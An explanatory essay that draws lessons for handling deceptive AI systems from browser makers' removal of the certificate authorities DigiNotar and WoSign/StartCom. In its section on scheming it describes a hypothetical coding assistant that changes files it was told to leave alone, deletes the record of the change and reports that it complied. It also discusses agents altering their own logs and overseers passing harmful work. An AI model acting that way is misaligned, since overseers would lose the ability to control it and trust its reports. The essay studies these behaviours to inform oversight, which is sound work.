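# Procedures for withdrawing trust from an AI system found to be deceptive: lessons from the removal of certificate authorities

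## Certificate authorities, browser root programs and deceptive AI

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues digital certificates, electronic documents that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs their software will trust. Since 2011 they have withdrawn trust from several CAs, some of which had lied or hidden a breach. People in the field call this withdrawal distrust. Companies and governments that use artificial intelligence (AI) face a comparable decision when they learn that an AI system has deceived the people responsible for it. They can keep using the system, restrict it or shut it down, and any of these may harm people who had no part in the deception. The certificate system has a longer record of such decisions, and much of it is public.

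### How a browser checks a website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to establish that the server answering it belongs to the bank. Encryption alone cannot do this. Web encryption relies on pairs of mathematically related keys. The bank publishes its public key and keeps the matching private key secret, and a message locked with the public key opens only with the private one. But an impostor can also make a key pair and present its own public key as the bank's. Milton Mueller's *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* traces the remedy to a 1978 proposal that a trusted third party sign a statement linking a key to its owner. The statement is called a certificate, and the third party is called a certificate authority (CA).

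Before signing a certificate, the CA must check that the applicant controls the web address. Google's *How the Chrome Root Program Keeps Users Safe* (2023) describes one method, in which the CA gives the applicant a random value to post on the site and then looks for it there.

When the browser connects, the bank's server sends its certificate. The browser checks that the certificate names the right address, has not expired and carries a valid CA signature. The signer is usually an intermediate CA, whose own certificate is signed by a higher CA. The browser follows these signatures upward until it reaches a root certificate, which the root CA signed itself. No higher CA vouches for the root. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that the chain of vouching has to stop somewhere, and that on the web it stops at a list. This list is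 the root store, the trusted root certificates that came with the browser or the operating system. If the root is there and the remaining checks succeed, the browser opens an encrypted connection. Otherwise the visitor sees a warning or an error page. The visitor never makes a decision about the CA, and most visitors could not name it.

### Why one bad CA endangers every site

A trusted CA can issue a certificate for almost any website. Even if a bank chooses a careful CA, browsers will accept a certificate for the bank's address from any other CA that chains to their root store. If an attacker obtains such a certificate from a careless or dishonest CA and can also divert the bank's traffic, they can pose as the bank without triggering a warning. Google says this is why each added CA increases the attack surface, and cites a large attack on web users in Iran in 2011 that relied on a compromised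 CA.

A CA's power to issue certificates for any website is only partly limited. A website owner can publish a record naming the CAs allowed to issue for its address, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's minimum rules, require CAs to check that record before issuing. Because the CA itself does the checking, this restrains only honest CAs. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* restrict the website certificates of government-run CAs to their own governments' top-level domains, which limits the damage such a CA could do. Commercial CAs face no such general restriction. Users also can't easily opt out of a CA, because CAs sign one another's certificates and it is hard to know which intermediates depend on which root.

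### The root programs and their demands

A software maker's root program is the team and rules by which it chooses which CAs to trust. Mozilla runs one for Firefox, Google for Chrome, Apple for its operating systems and Microsoft for Windows. Chrome used to rely on the operating system's list. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*, the browser began moving to its own list with version 105 on every major platform except iOS, where Apple's rules prevented it. A CA can therefore lose its trusted status in one program and keep it in another. Governments take part in the system, and some run CAs, but Mueller finds that they do not govern it.

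The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software makers, adopted the Baseline Requirements in November 2011 and has revised them dozens of times since. They set out how a CA must check that an applicant controls a web address, how long a certificate may last and when the CA must cancel it. By their own terms, they bind no one until browser makers adopt and enforce them. A CA follows them because it would otherwise lose its place in the root stores. Issuing a certificate in breach of the rules is called misissuance, even if no one is harmed.

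All CAs in these programs must pass an independent audit every year. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) allows no gap in the audits, from the day a CA generates its root key until it destroys the key or the root leaves the store. The CA hires the auditor, but Mozilla can reject an audit and demand another from a new auditor at the CA's expense. For audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla also requires each CA to obtain a confidential report describing its controls, the auditor's tests of them and anything left out of the testing. The CA must hand over the report within 30 days of a request. Mozilla says in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that the aim is to make CA operations easier to understand and audit. Apple (2026) has drafted a similar requirement for July 2027.

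Between audits, the programs rely on incident reports. A CA that breaks any rule must report it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, however small the effect. In 2026 Let's Encrypt, a free CA that issues a majority of the web's basic certificates, reported that its policy document lacked a required statement of adherence to the root programs' policies. The reporter, aaron (2026), wrote that Let's Encrypt had known of the 15 June deadline and failed to make the change in time. Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* also requires a CA to notify Mozilla separately of a serious security flaw within 24 hours of learning of it. Admitting a fault is thus routine, and no CA expects removal for a single minor report. Google may distrust a CA for knowingly breaking the rules, obscuring an incident, or a sustained pattern of failure or slow and opaque communication, among other grounds.

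### Certificate Transparency

Incident reports depend largely on the CA's own candour. Certificate Transparency (CT) gives outsiders a separate source of evidence through public, append-only logs of certificates that anyone can search. A bank can look up its own domain and find a certificate it never requested. The logs do not stop a CA from issuing that certificate, but they make it much harder to hide.

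The CA first sends a draft, called a precertificate, to a log, which returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) showing when the log received it. The CA can then place the SCT in the finished certificate, where browsers can read it. Since 15 June 2026 Google has required CAs to record every precertificate in at least one recognised log before they issue the certificate. Mozilla treats a logged precertificate as a binding intention to issue, so it counts a precertificate that breaks the rules as misissuance even when no finished certificate exists.

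SCTs matter for distrust because a CA sets the start date on its own certificates and could falsify it. Suppose Google finds on 15 March 2027 that a CA is issuing a type of certificate for which it has not declared any automated means of issuance. Google's current policy sets a cut-off 90 days later, on 13 June. A bank's certificate with an SCT of 10 June keeps working until it expires, which is mid-September at the latest under the limits then in force. If the CA issues another certificate on 20 June but dates it 10 June, Chrome refuses it because its SCT is dated 20 June. To get round the cut-off, the CA would need the log's operator to falsify the SCT as well.

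### The sanctions

Root programs can take many measures short of removing a CA. The measures differ mainly in how many working websites they affect.

| Sanction | What stops working | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | One certificate | Everything else the CA has issued |
| Limited scope | Certificates for a given purpose or outside permitted domains | The CA's other certificates |
| Refusal of new certificates | Certificates issued after a set date | Older certificates, until they expire |
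| Full removal | All certificates that depend on the root | Uses where someone has installed the root by hand |
| Active block | All certificates that depend on the root, even if a user installs it | Nothing |

A CA revokes a certificate by cancelling it before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum gives the CA 24 hours to do this when someone has compromised the site's private key or when the check on control of the address was unreliable. The limit is five days for most other misissuance and seven days for an intermediate CA's certificate. Mozilla grants no exceptions, and repeated unjustified delay can lead to the CA's removal. Microsoft can demand that a CA revoke a certificate, and the CA then has 24 hours to comply or ask for an exception.

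The root programs apply the other measures. Mozilla can switch off a root's "trust bit" for websites while leaving the root valid for email, or the reverse. Microsoft can similarly remove a single permitted use from a root. Microsoft's harshest measure, "Disallow", blocks a root even if a user installs it manually. Google can also override users by showing an error page that they cannot click past.

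Staged distrust takes effect in steps, usually by refusing only new certificates. Microsoft (2025) did this in February 2025 to roots belonging to the CA Entrust, rejecting only certificates issued after 16 April. Older certificates stay trusted until they expire. Their maximum lifetime was 825 days in 2018. It has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, so staged distrust will finish much sooner than it once did.

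A removal does not always imply misconduct. Google and Mozilla retire website roots once their keys are 15 years old. Mozilla (2026) listed 33 changes to its root store for March and April 2026, of which 13 were complete removals, 19 withdrew a trust bit and one set a cut-off date for new website certificates. These totals alone do not show which changes were routine and which were responses to misconduct.

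### Value against risk

Google requires every CA in its store to "provide value to Chrome end users that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". A new CA must demonstrate this before Google admits it, and an established CA must continue to meet the test. Under the 2026 policy, value depends mainly on whether the CA is actively issuing website certificates, how many valid ones are visible across the internet, and how much Chrome relies on them to secure connections. Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025) applied the test to roots that issue only test certificates. Even if such a root has a clean record, it exposes users to some risk and provides them with almost no value.

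The test has no formula or threshold. Google evaluates incidents case by case and makes the final decision itself, and Mozilla reserves the right to remove a root at any time and for any reason. Because a CA's value rises with use, a heavily used CA can offset more risk than a small one can.

### Scheming and AI overseers

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers or users would reject. A system's "aims" are what its behaviour consistently works towards, and having them does not require consciousness or human-like malice.

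Most false statements by AI systems do not involve scheming. A model that skips a row when adding up a column of figures has made an error. A model that invents a court case with a plausible citation has produced what is often called a hallucination. Its training made that text likely, and misleading the reader serves no further end. By contrast, a coding assistant is scheming if it is told to leave a colleague's files alone, changes them anyway to finish the job, deletes the record of the change, and reports that it followed its instructions. The hidden conduct makes this scheming, but the report may read exactly like an honest mistake. Investigators therefore cannot rely on a false statement alone and have to examine the system's actions, its working notes where they exist, and how its behaviour varies with the chance of discovery. The boundary is not always sharp, and a single lie to cover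 a shortcut fits the definition of scheming less well than a concealed aim pursued over many tasks.

An AI overseer is an AI system that monitors, grades or audits other AI systems. It might flag forbidden actions by a coding assistant, score another model's answers during training, or test a new model before release. People use overseers because AI systems produce more text and take more actions than humans could review. An overseer can miss problems by mistake, but a scheming overseer could also pass work that it had recognised as harmful.

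CAs can be compared with AI systems because the people who rely on them cannot check them directly. Someone visiting a bank's website cannot inspect the CA's records or watch its staff check an application, and someone using an AI model cannot tell from its billions of internal numbers what it is working towards. Website visitors depend on a root program to examine the CA, and AI users usually depend on the developer to examine the model. These examiners get some of their information from the CA or model itself, which may hide its conduct. The resemblance is closest for AI overseers, because their job, like a CA's, is to vouch for others.

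## DigiNotar, 2011: a concealed breach and removal within days

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold website certificates and issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. It also supplied certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system, which services such as vehicle and land registration relied on. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over its servers and issued certificates in the names of Google, Mozilla, the CIA and many others. DigiNotar found out in July but did not tell the browser makers. They learned of it at the end of August, after an attacker had spent weeks using one of the certificates against Google users in Iran.

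### From the first intrusion to bankruptcy

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest account of the breach. It is the final report of Fox-IT, a security company that investigated first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through the office network, and on 1 July reached the section that held the CA servers. Attempts to sign certificates began the next day. The first successful attempt, on 10 July, produced a certificate valid for any address under google.com. By midnight the intruder had made 283 rogue certificates, and made another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July.

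DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, when a routine automated test that had stopped working came back into service. The test compared issued certificates with the company's office records, and some certificates had no record. Staff revoked the ones they could find, discovered more over the following week, and brought in an outside security firm. On 28 July they learned that a computer in Iran had checked the status of a rogue certificate. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the breach, and had not told the browser makers or the public.

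DigiNotar had failed to revoke at least one fraudulent certificate for Google. From 4 August an attacker used it on a large scale to direct people in Iran to an impostor of Google, probably by planting false entries in the directories that translate web addresses. Many browsers check with the issuing CA whether a certificate has been revoked. Because DigiNotar's server had no record of a revocation for this one, it returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of those addresses were in Iran, and a sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays and private networks that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is less certain, because many users can share one address and some old browsers never made the check. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the attacker could have stolen login cookies, read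 stored mail and used the mailbox to reset passwords for other services.

On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning that Chrome had displayed because the rogue certificate failed an extra check Chrome ran on certificates for Google's own sites. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GovCERT, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. Its software had no record of the certificate, so staff had to create another with the same serial number before they could revoke it.

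Google told Mozilla on the same day. Mozilla immediately announced that new versions of Firefox would stop trusting DigiNotar's root because the extent of the misissuance was unclear (Nightingale, 2011, *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate*). It began releasing the updates late on 30 August.

DigiNotar's public statement of 30 August played the breach down. According to the translation in *DigiNotar breach* (Frantzen, 2011), the company said that the rogue certificates came from a single intermediate CA and told customers that browser warnings about its certificates were wrong in 99.9% of cases. A list that came out on 4 September named six CAs, so the statement was false. The people who drafted it may not have known this, but DigiNotar had reason to know, because on 27 July it had revoked a rogue Yahoo certificate signed by one of the other five. Vasco, DigiNotar's parent company, expected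 the effect on DigiNotar's website certificate business to be "minimal", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out rogue government certificates. Overnight the Dutch government withdrew its own trust in DigiNotar and, with Vasco's agreement, took over running the company's certificate systems. On 14 September the telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures. A court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 22 days after the rogue Google certificate became widely known.

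### Logs kept on the compromised servers

Fox-IT could not fully establish which of DigiNotar's CAs the intruder had misused or how many rogue certificates were in circulation. Its count of 531 was a minimum because it included only log entries with conspicuous names, such as those of intelligence agencies and rival CAs, or boasts in Farsi. A rogue certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch business would have looked legitimate. Investigators never found the certificates for 198 of the 531 entries, and the log did not record the serial numbers that a CA needs to revoke certificates.

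A more serious problem was that each CA server stored its own logs, with no separate, secure copy. The intruder had compromised all eight servers. They belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password, which Prins found to be weak, gave access to them all. With full administrative rights, the intruder could change or delete the logs, and had deleted some. Investigators found the serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran only in a deleted database file they recovered. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that suspicious log entries could suggest unauthorized activity, but their absence could not rule it out.

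In the interim report of 5 September, Prins wrote that the logs on the server that issued government certificates "validate as correct" and that there was no sign of deleted log files, in contrast to the other breached servers. Prins cautioned, however, that two serial numbers on the server matched no known certificate. In the final report, eleven months later, Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that someone, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging on that server for about eight hours on 2 July. They also described how an intruder could have left an apparently complete log by copying the database and logs, issuing certificates, and then restoring the copies. A check for altered entries might well pass such a log, because every entry in it would be genuine.

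The CAs' private keys were in a separate hardware device, and a key worked only after an employee had inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. A paper record of when staff used each card would have been outside the intruder's reach and might have ruled out misuse of several CAs, but DigiNotar could not produce one. Investigators ruled out misuse of only one CA, which served card payments in shops, because DigiNotar said its smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout. On six of the eight servers, automatically signed revocation lists showed that keys had been active and open to misuse.

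An AI agent that can edit the files recording its own actions would put investigators in much the same position. A clean log would be weak evidence in the agent's favour unless there was a copy it could not alter.

The gaps also made it impossible to set a date before which DigiNotar's certificates could be trusted. The intruder might have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so Fox-IT concluded that even certificates apparently issued before the breach were unreliable. Browsers therefore could not use the staged distrust that Google and Mozilla later applied to Symantec, a far larger CA. Fox-IT recommended removing every CA on the compromised servers except the one for card payments. It had proof of misuse for six of them. For the others, it relied on the intruder's access and on DigiNotar's inability to show that their keys had been inactive.

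Ordinary supervision had given no warning. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, found that officials had relied heavily on DigiNotar's outside auditor, whose latest report dated from March 2011. Auditors never visited Dutch CAs unannounced. DigiNotar had a contractual duty to report serious incidents affecting its government service, but that safeguard also depended on the company's candour.

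### Why Mozilla removed DigiNotar and kept Comodo

Johnathan Nightingale, Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, gave three reasons in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* for making the removal complete and permanent. DigiNotar had known of the fraudulent certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own site for browser add-ons. The scope of the breach remained unknown because the intruder had issued some certificates without proper logging. The attacks were also real, with several reports of the certificates in use.

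Nightingale contrasted this with Comodo, another CA. In March 2011 intruders had broken into Comodo's Italian partners and obtained nine certificates for sites including Google, Microsoft, Skype and Yahoo. Comodo detected the fraud, contained it and told Mozilla immediately. Mozilla blocked the certificates and left Comodo's roots in place. The same person may have been behind both breaches, since Fox-IT found a signature from the Comodo breach on one of DigiNotar's servers.

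Many readers of Mozilla's announcements thought Comodo had been treated too leniently. One Dutch commenter, Peter Breur, suspected that DigiNotar was removed because it was too small to sue the browser makers. Mozilla did not give size as a reason, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show whether it mattered. Comodo was larger, it reported at once, and it could list the certificates involved. Even if DigiNotar had been candid, its inability to say how many certificates existed might have justified removal.

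DigiNotar detected the breach 16 days before the large-scale attack on Google users began. If it had told the browser makers then, they could have blocked its root in time to protect many of those users, even though nobody yet knew about the certificate the attacker would use.

A commenter called ldpreload argued that removing Comodo would teach other CAs never to publicise a mistake, however well they had handled it. Daniel Cheng made a similar point about DigiNotar under Mozilla's first announcement, predicting that the next CA would hide its faults better. Others replied that DigiNotar's offence was that it had told no one. Treating disclosure more leniently than concealment answers both worries, but only if concealed breaches tend to come to light. DigiNotar's breach came to light because Chrome had a special check for Google's sites and one user in Iran reported the warning.

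### The exemption for Dutch government certificates

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla's first update exempted DigiNotar's PKIoverheid certificates, which chained up to a root belonging to the Dutch state. GovCERT had advised that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately and that the breach had not reached them. The Register (2011) reported that Google, and possibly Microsoft, had also exempted them.

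GovCERT had little independent evidence for this advice. According to the Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the government's response (*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*), DigiNotar itself told GovCERT on the morning of 30 August that only its own-brand certificates were affected. Further calls over the next two days produced nothing new, and officials waited for Fox-IT. The assurance Mozilla received in the government's name thus seems to have been based largely on claims by DigiNotar, the company under suspicion.

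Daniel Veditz of Mozilla told a reader that Mozilla had no evidence of a problem with the government certificates and had the government's assurances, but that he had doubts and Mozilla would wait for an outside audit. According to a note in the code, the exemption was there at the Dutch government's request. A reviewer objected that this made it look as if Mozilla had yielded to pressure, in a comment preserved on Launchpad, a site for software projects. Markham (2011), in *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, replied to critics on 1 September that the exemption was justified and matched what other browsers were doing.

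Mozilla's exemption for the government's certificates lasted only a few days. After Fox-IT reported on 2 September, the government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla removed the exemption in an update released on 6 September. Fox-IT had not found any certificate that it could prove was a rogue government one, but nobody could rule out the possibility any longer. Mozilla had at first spared these certificates because it had no evidence against them, but now it required evidence that they were safe. Requiring such evidence fits a case in which the intruder controlled the evidence, and by 30 August Mozilla already knew that DigiNotar had concealed the breach.

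The government had good reason to want more time. Dirkx found that the government had no list of which public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates or what for. Officials feared trouble with payments, court documents, the population register, benefits and policing. Microsoft planned to block the certificates through an automatic update on 6 September. At the government's request, it delayed the automatic update by a week in the Netherlands and offered it there as an optional download. Microsoft had hesitated to agree because it worried that it would lose users' trust if it acted later than its competitors. It also refused to issue a joint press release because it did not want to appear to take direction from a government on security.

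The delay left Dutch Windows users without automatic protection for another week, but it gave organisations time to replace their certificates. On 8 September lawyers still had about 13,000 to replace, and the government set up seven teams of specialists to help municipalities. On 14 September, however, OPTA, the regulator, ordered DigiNotar to revoke all its certificates for legally binding signatures, and affected parties, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court. In November DigiNotar's administrators revoked most of the remaining certificates, but not those used by the tax administration, which had added safeguards and accepted the remaining risk.

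Dependence on DigiNotar also limited the investigation. Fox-IT could not examine two systems because the tax and customs administration needed them running. Dirkx nevertheless judged that services had suffered no major damage in the end, and credited this partly to luck because the worst news came on a Friday, which left a weekend for the first emergency measures.

### "Judge, jury and executioner"

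Commenting on Mozilla's announcement of the full removal, Ken Dawber argued that, whatever DigiNotar had done, one organisation should not act as judge, jury and executioner without a fair trial, and that outside parties should decide. Dawber also objected that the removal punished large numbers of DigiNotar's customers who had done nothing wrong. Dawber accepted that users needed some protection in the meantime, but doubted that this required removing the whole root, and proposed that another competent authority take temporary control of DigiNotar.

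Veditz replied that a new operator could not recall the fraudulent certificates already in circulation, and that Mozilla did not know enough to block only those. He called the harm to DigiNotar's customers unfortunate but said that leaving the root in place endangered far more people. He answered the charge itself by saying that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, that Mozilla's decision affected only its own users, and that anyone who disagreed could choose another browser.

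Veditz had the stronger argument about the emergency. The Dutch state took control of DigiNotar, much as Dawber had suggested, but this did not make the certificates already issued trustworthy. A hearing before the block would have left people in Iran exposed while it took place. Veditz's point about choosing another browser is weaker, because a Dutch municipality could not choose its visitors' browsers, and by then the other main browser makers were dropping DigiNotar too. Veditz also dealt mainly with DigiNotar, which had no right to be trusted, whereas Dawber was at least as concerned about its customers.

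The urgency justified blocking DigiNotar at once, but it was not a reason to make the block permanent in the same decision. Mozilla could have blocked the root immediately and left readmission to a later review, perhaps by outsiders. DigiNotar soon went bankrupt, which made readmission moot, and formal routes of appeal received closer attention only in later disputes over the CAs DarkMatter and TrustCor.

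## WoSign and StartCom, 2016: proving deliberate deception

DigiNotar had concealed an intruder's work, but in 2016 Mozilla suspected another CA, WoSign, of deliberately breaking the rules itself and then lying about it. WoSign was a Chinese company owned by Qihoo 360, which makes its own web browser. Mozilla had no access to WoSign's servers, so it built its case from published certificates, CT logs and company registers. It published its findings on 26 September, and WoSign admitted the central charges eleven days later.

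The inquiry began with a different fault. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) reports that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told Google on 17 August that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. A flaw in WoSign's free service had let applicants who controlled one web address add others that nobody had checked. WoSign had revoked the GitHub certificates in 2015 but had not investigated further, and it issued several more bad certificates before an unrelated upgrade removed the flaw. Mozilla's public list of such problems, *CA/WoSign Issues*, included WoSign's reply to each charge. Mozilla cleared WoSign of blame for one problem, a certificate for a site that an attacker had briefly controlled.

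### The SHA-1 ban and how a false date evades it

A CA signs a certificate by signing a short summary of its contents, which is computed with a formula called a hash function. SHA-1 was the usual hash function for years, but it had become too weak. If an attacker can construct two certificates with the same summary, a CA's signature on a harmless one is also valid for the other, which might give the attacker the powers of a CA. The CA/Browser Forum therefore banned CAs from issuing SHA-1 certificates as of 1 January 2016, and gave them more than fourteen months' notice.

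Firefox and Chrome enforced the ban by refusing any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after 1 January 2016. The CA itself writes that date. Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, by Gervase Markham and three colleagues, points out that a CA could therefore sign a SHA-1 certificate in 2016, date it 2015 and get it past the browsers.

Some customers badly wanted such certificates because old equipment, such as card terminals, could not handle the replacement, SHA-256. In February 2016 the payment company Worldpay asked for eight, and after a public discussion the browser makers reluctantly let the CA Symantec issue them. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, attended the meeting where the request was discussed, so WoSign had every reason to know how seriously browser makers took the ban and that a CA needed their permission to make an exception.

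### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

The format of a certificate can reveal which software template produced it. From May 2015 WoSign issued some SHA-1 certificates from a template that set their expiry to midnight, Chinese time, on the night of 29 December 2016. Mozilla found 939 of them. Almost all had start dates on Chinese working days and start times in working hours, with a dip at lunchtime, so WoSign's staff evidently issued them by hand. Of those with weekend start dates, 13 were dated on Saturdays and four on a Sunday that was officially a working day. The other 62 were all dated 20 December 2015, an ordinary Sunday, and their start times were spread over the full 24 hours.

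The investigators thought it highly unlikely that staff had come in that Sunday and approved a record number of requests around the clock. They concluded that WoSign had made the certificates later and backdated them. This was a strong inference, but it relied on the office's usual work patterns, and an exception was possible.

Cryptographic evidence shows that six of the 62 certificates had false start dates. These were extended-validation certificates, which involve a check on the company behind the site and needed SCTs to get a special display in Chrome. A CA obtains the SCT before it signs the finished certificate, so WoSign cannot have signed these six before the dates of their SCTs, which were 10 to 28 days after the start dates. Three SCTs were from January 2016, the latest from 18 January, so WoSign must have signed those certificates after the ban began. The other three were from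 31 December and do not show whether WoSign signed the certificates just before the deadline or after it.

Mozilla checked whether WoSign's start dates were always approximate by comparing them with the SCT timestamps on all 898 WoSign extended-validation certificates that had SCTs. Most of the gaps were under three hours, and none exceeded 51 hours except those of the six certificates in question. The other outliers all dated from 27 July 2016, when WoSign said it had trouble connecting to Google's logs. Ordinary delay therefore could not explain a gap of ten days. The comparison did not rule out WoSign's defence that a bug was responsible, because a bug could have affected only these six orders.

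Investigators could make the same kind of comparison with an AI system suspected of falsifying its records. One odd entry may be an error, but if a separate system has logged thousands of the AI's ordinary actions, investigators can check how often such errors normally occur.

Two more of the 62 certificates came from a test in June 2016. A researcher at the security company Computest was examining StartEncrypt, an automatic service run by the Israeli CA StartCom. By changing one value in a request, the researcher obtained two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. They had clearly been issued in June, so the test showed that WoSign's systems could still put the December date on a new certificate. WoSign said it had stopped using the code on that day.

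The evidence for the remaining 54 was entirely circumstantial. Many had a SHA-256 counterpart for the same site dated 2016, which suggested that WoSign had issued both together, in one case as late as June. In *WoSign and StartCom*, Markham (2016) invited public comment on the report, and Andrew Ayer soon pointed out that the two June certificates had different keys and serial numbers, contrary to what Mozilla had written. Markham corrected the text and replied that the pairs were only a way to guess how long the practice had lasted, and that the case did not depend on them.

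### The undisclosed purchase of StartCom

StartCom was popular for its free and cheap certificates. In November 2015 WoSign acquired all of it through a chain of companies. WoSign owned a firm in Hong Kong, which owned one in Britain, which owned StartCom. Wang was a director of every company in the chain. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) traced the purchase through the public registers of the three jurisdictions. The purchase was legal, but Mozilla required CAs to report a change of ownership, and neither company had done so.

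The two companies had also denied their common ownership. In February 2016 Mozilla's staff asked about the relationship and pointed out the rule. Wang replied that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed, and the next day described the British firm as one of StartCom's shareholders, although it was the only one. Eddy Nigg, StartCom's usual representative, wrote of a long-standing business relationship. On 2 September Wang was still calling the two companies independent. When a former StartCom employee tried to publicise the facts, StartCom threatened legal action. The two CAs had also cast separate votes on seven ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, whose rules allow affiliated companies only one vote, though the extra vote never decided the result.

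Wang answered Markham's findings by saying that the transaction was not yet complete. Ten days later WoSign announced "an equity investment" in StartCom, but still maintained that the two companies had separate systems.

Serial numbers showed otherwise. WoSign's certificates had serial numbers of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to F), and in its recent certificates the first digit was always between 1 and 6. WoSign gave Mozilla the code that it said generated the numbers, but that code would produce any first digit from 1 to F. Ten certificates in a row would fit the pattern by chance only about once in 10,000 attempts. Mozilla could not explain the quirk, but could still use it to recognise certificates from WoSign's system. StartCom's website closed for an upgrade on 18 December 2015, and from that day its new certificates showed the same quirk. StartCom also began using intermediate CAs with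 names in WoSign's style, and its quiet days moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. Mozilla concluded that StartCom was now using WoSign's system or a copy of it.

### Two explanations of the Tyro certificates

A certificate for Tyro, an Australian payment company, connected the false dates with the hidden purchase. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate from the CA GeoTrust was due to expire on 7 June 2016, and GeoTrust issued a SHA-256 replacement on 24 May. On 8 June, however, a SHA-1 certificate for Tyro from StartCom appeared in a CT log. Its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed.

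Mozilla thought the more plausible explanation was that Tyro had discovered in May that GeoTrust could not supply another SHA-1 certificate without a public exception, and that StartCom had sold it a backdated one. For the innocent explanation to be true, Tyro would have had to turn to a small CA it had never used, six months before it needed a new certificate and just before Christmas, when payment companies avoid changing their systems. StartCom would then have made the certificate by hand during its own shutdown, and Tyro would have kept it unused until its old one was about to expire.

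Each part of the innocent explanation was possible, but together they required a long run of coincidences. The certificate's format was further evidence against that explanation. It combined the new serial numbers with one of StartCom's old intermediate CAs and the fixed expiry date from WoSign's SHA-1 template. Mozilla knew of only one other StartCom certificate with this combination, and it was also for Tyro.

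Outsiders then strengthened the case. Nick Lamb, a participant in Markham's discussion, found a notice, apparently from Tyro, that a trade blog had reproduced on 2 June 2016. The notice warned shops that Tyro's new certificate would not work on older versions of Windows XP. Rob Stradling of Comodo inferred that Tyro did not yet have the StartCom certificate, because a company that had held one since December would have had little reason to send that warning. Tyro also published a blog post on the affair and took it down within about a day, but a reader recovered a copy.

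The Tyro certificates were the best evidence of intent. They had the wrong date, went to a company that had just lost its supply of SHA-1 certificates, and used a format that no other customer received. A bug could cause the wrong date, but it is unlikely to produce that combination.

### WoSign's explanations and admissions

WoSign gave its account on 16 September (WoSign, 2016), ten days before Mozilla published the report. It conceded that eight SHA-1 certificates were improper and blamed software for all of them. For the six with SCTs, it said that customers had ordered before the deadline, that payment or document problems had delayed the orders, and that a bug had later sent both the old SHA-1 version and its SHA-256 replacement to the log. It attributed the two that Computest had obtained to a separate bug. It said the other SHA-1 certificates were normal orders from 2015, and their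 SHA-256 counterparts had gone to customers who came back for another certificate. WoSign also cited an email of 30 December 2015 in which Wang told staff to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates that night, with "NO EXCEPTION!"

A delayed order might explain an SCT from January, but not why six separate orders were all dated the same Sunday. WoSign's concessions were also suspicious, because it had admitted only the eight certificates whose real dates outsiders could establish without its help.

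On 7 October, WoSign published a new account and admitted to 64 backdated SHA-1 certificates, matching Mozilla's count of 62 plus the two for Tyro. It said some were backdated deliberately through a route built for the purpose, while others went through the same route by mistake because of bugs. Wang had approved the Tyro certificates. WoSign also accepted that it should have announced its purchase of StartCom earlier.

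| Certificates | Evidence of a false date | WoSign's position on 16 September | WoSign's position on 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with SCTs | Cryptographic | A bug | Backdated |
| Two obtained by Computest | Direct test | A bug | Backdated |
| The other 54 from that Sunday | Circumstantial | Normal orders from 2015 | Backdated |
| Two for Tyro | Circumstantial | Not yet at issue | Backdated with Wang's approval |

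Cryptographic evidence therefore proved that six of the 64 certificates had false dates, but it could not prove a motive for any of them. Mozilla inferred the rest, and the admission later confirmed its inferences. Mozilla had already proposed distrusting both CAs in its report of 26 September, before the admission, based on evidence that WoSign was still disputing.

### The sanction

Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, made the final decision. She published a draft in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016) on 13 October and invited objections. Mozilla announced the decision on 24 October in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). Firefox would reject certificates from either CA with a start date after 21 October, and Mozilla would block the known backdated ones individually. If anyone discovered further backdating to evade the cut-off, Mozilla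 would remove all the roots immediately and permanently. It gave "levels of deception" as its reason, since both companies kept denying the charges until there was enough evidence to prove them.

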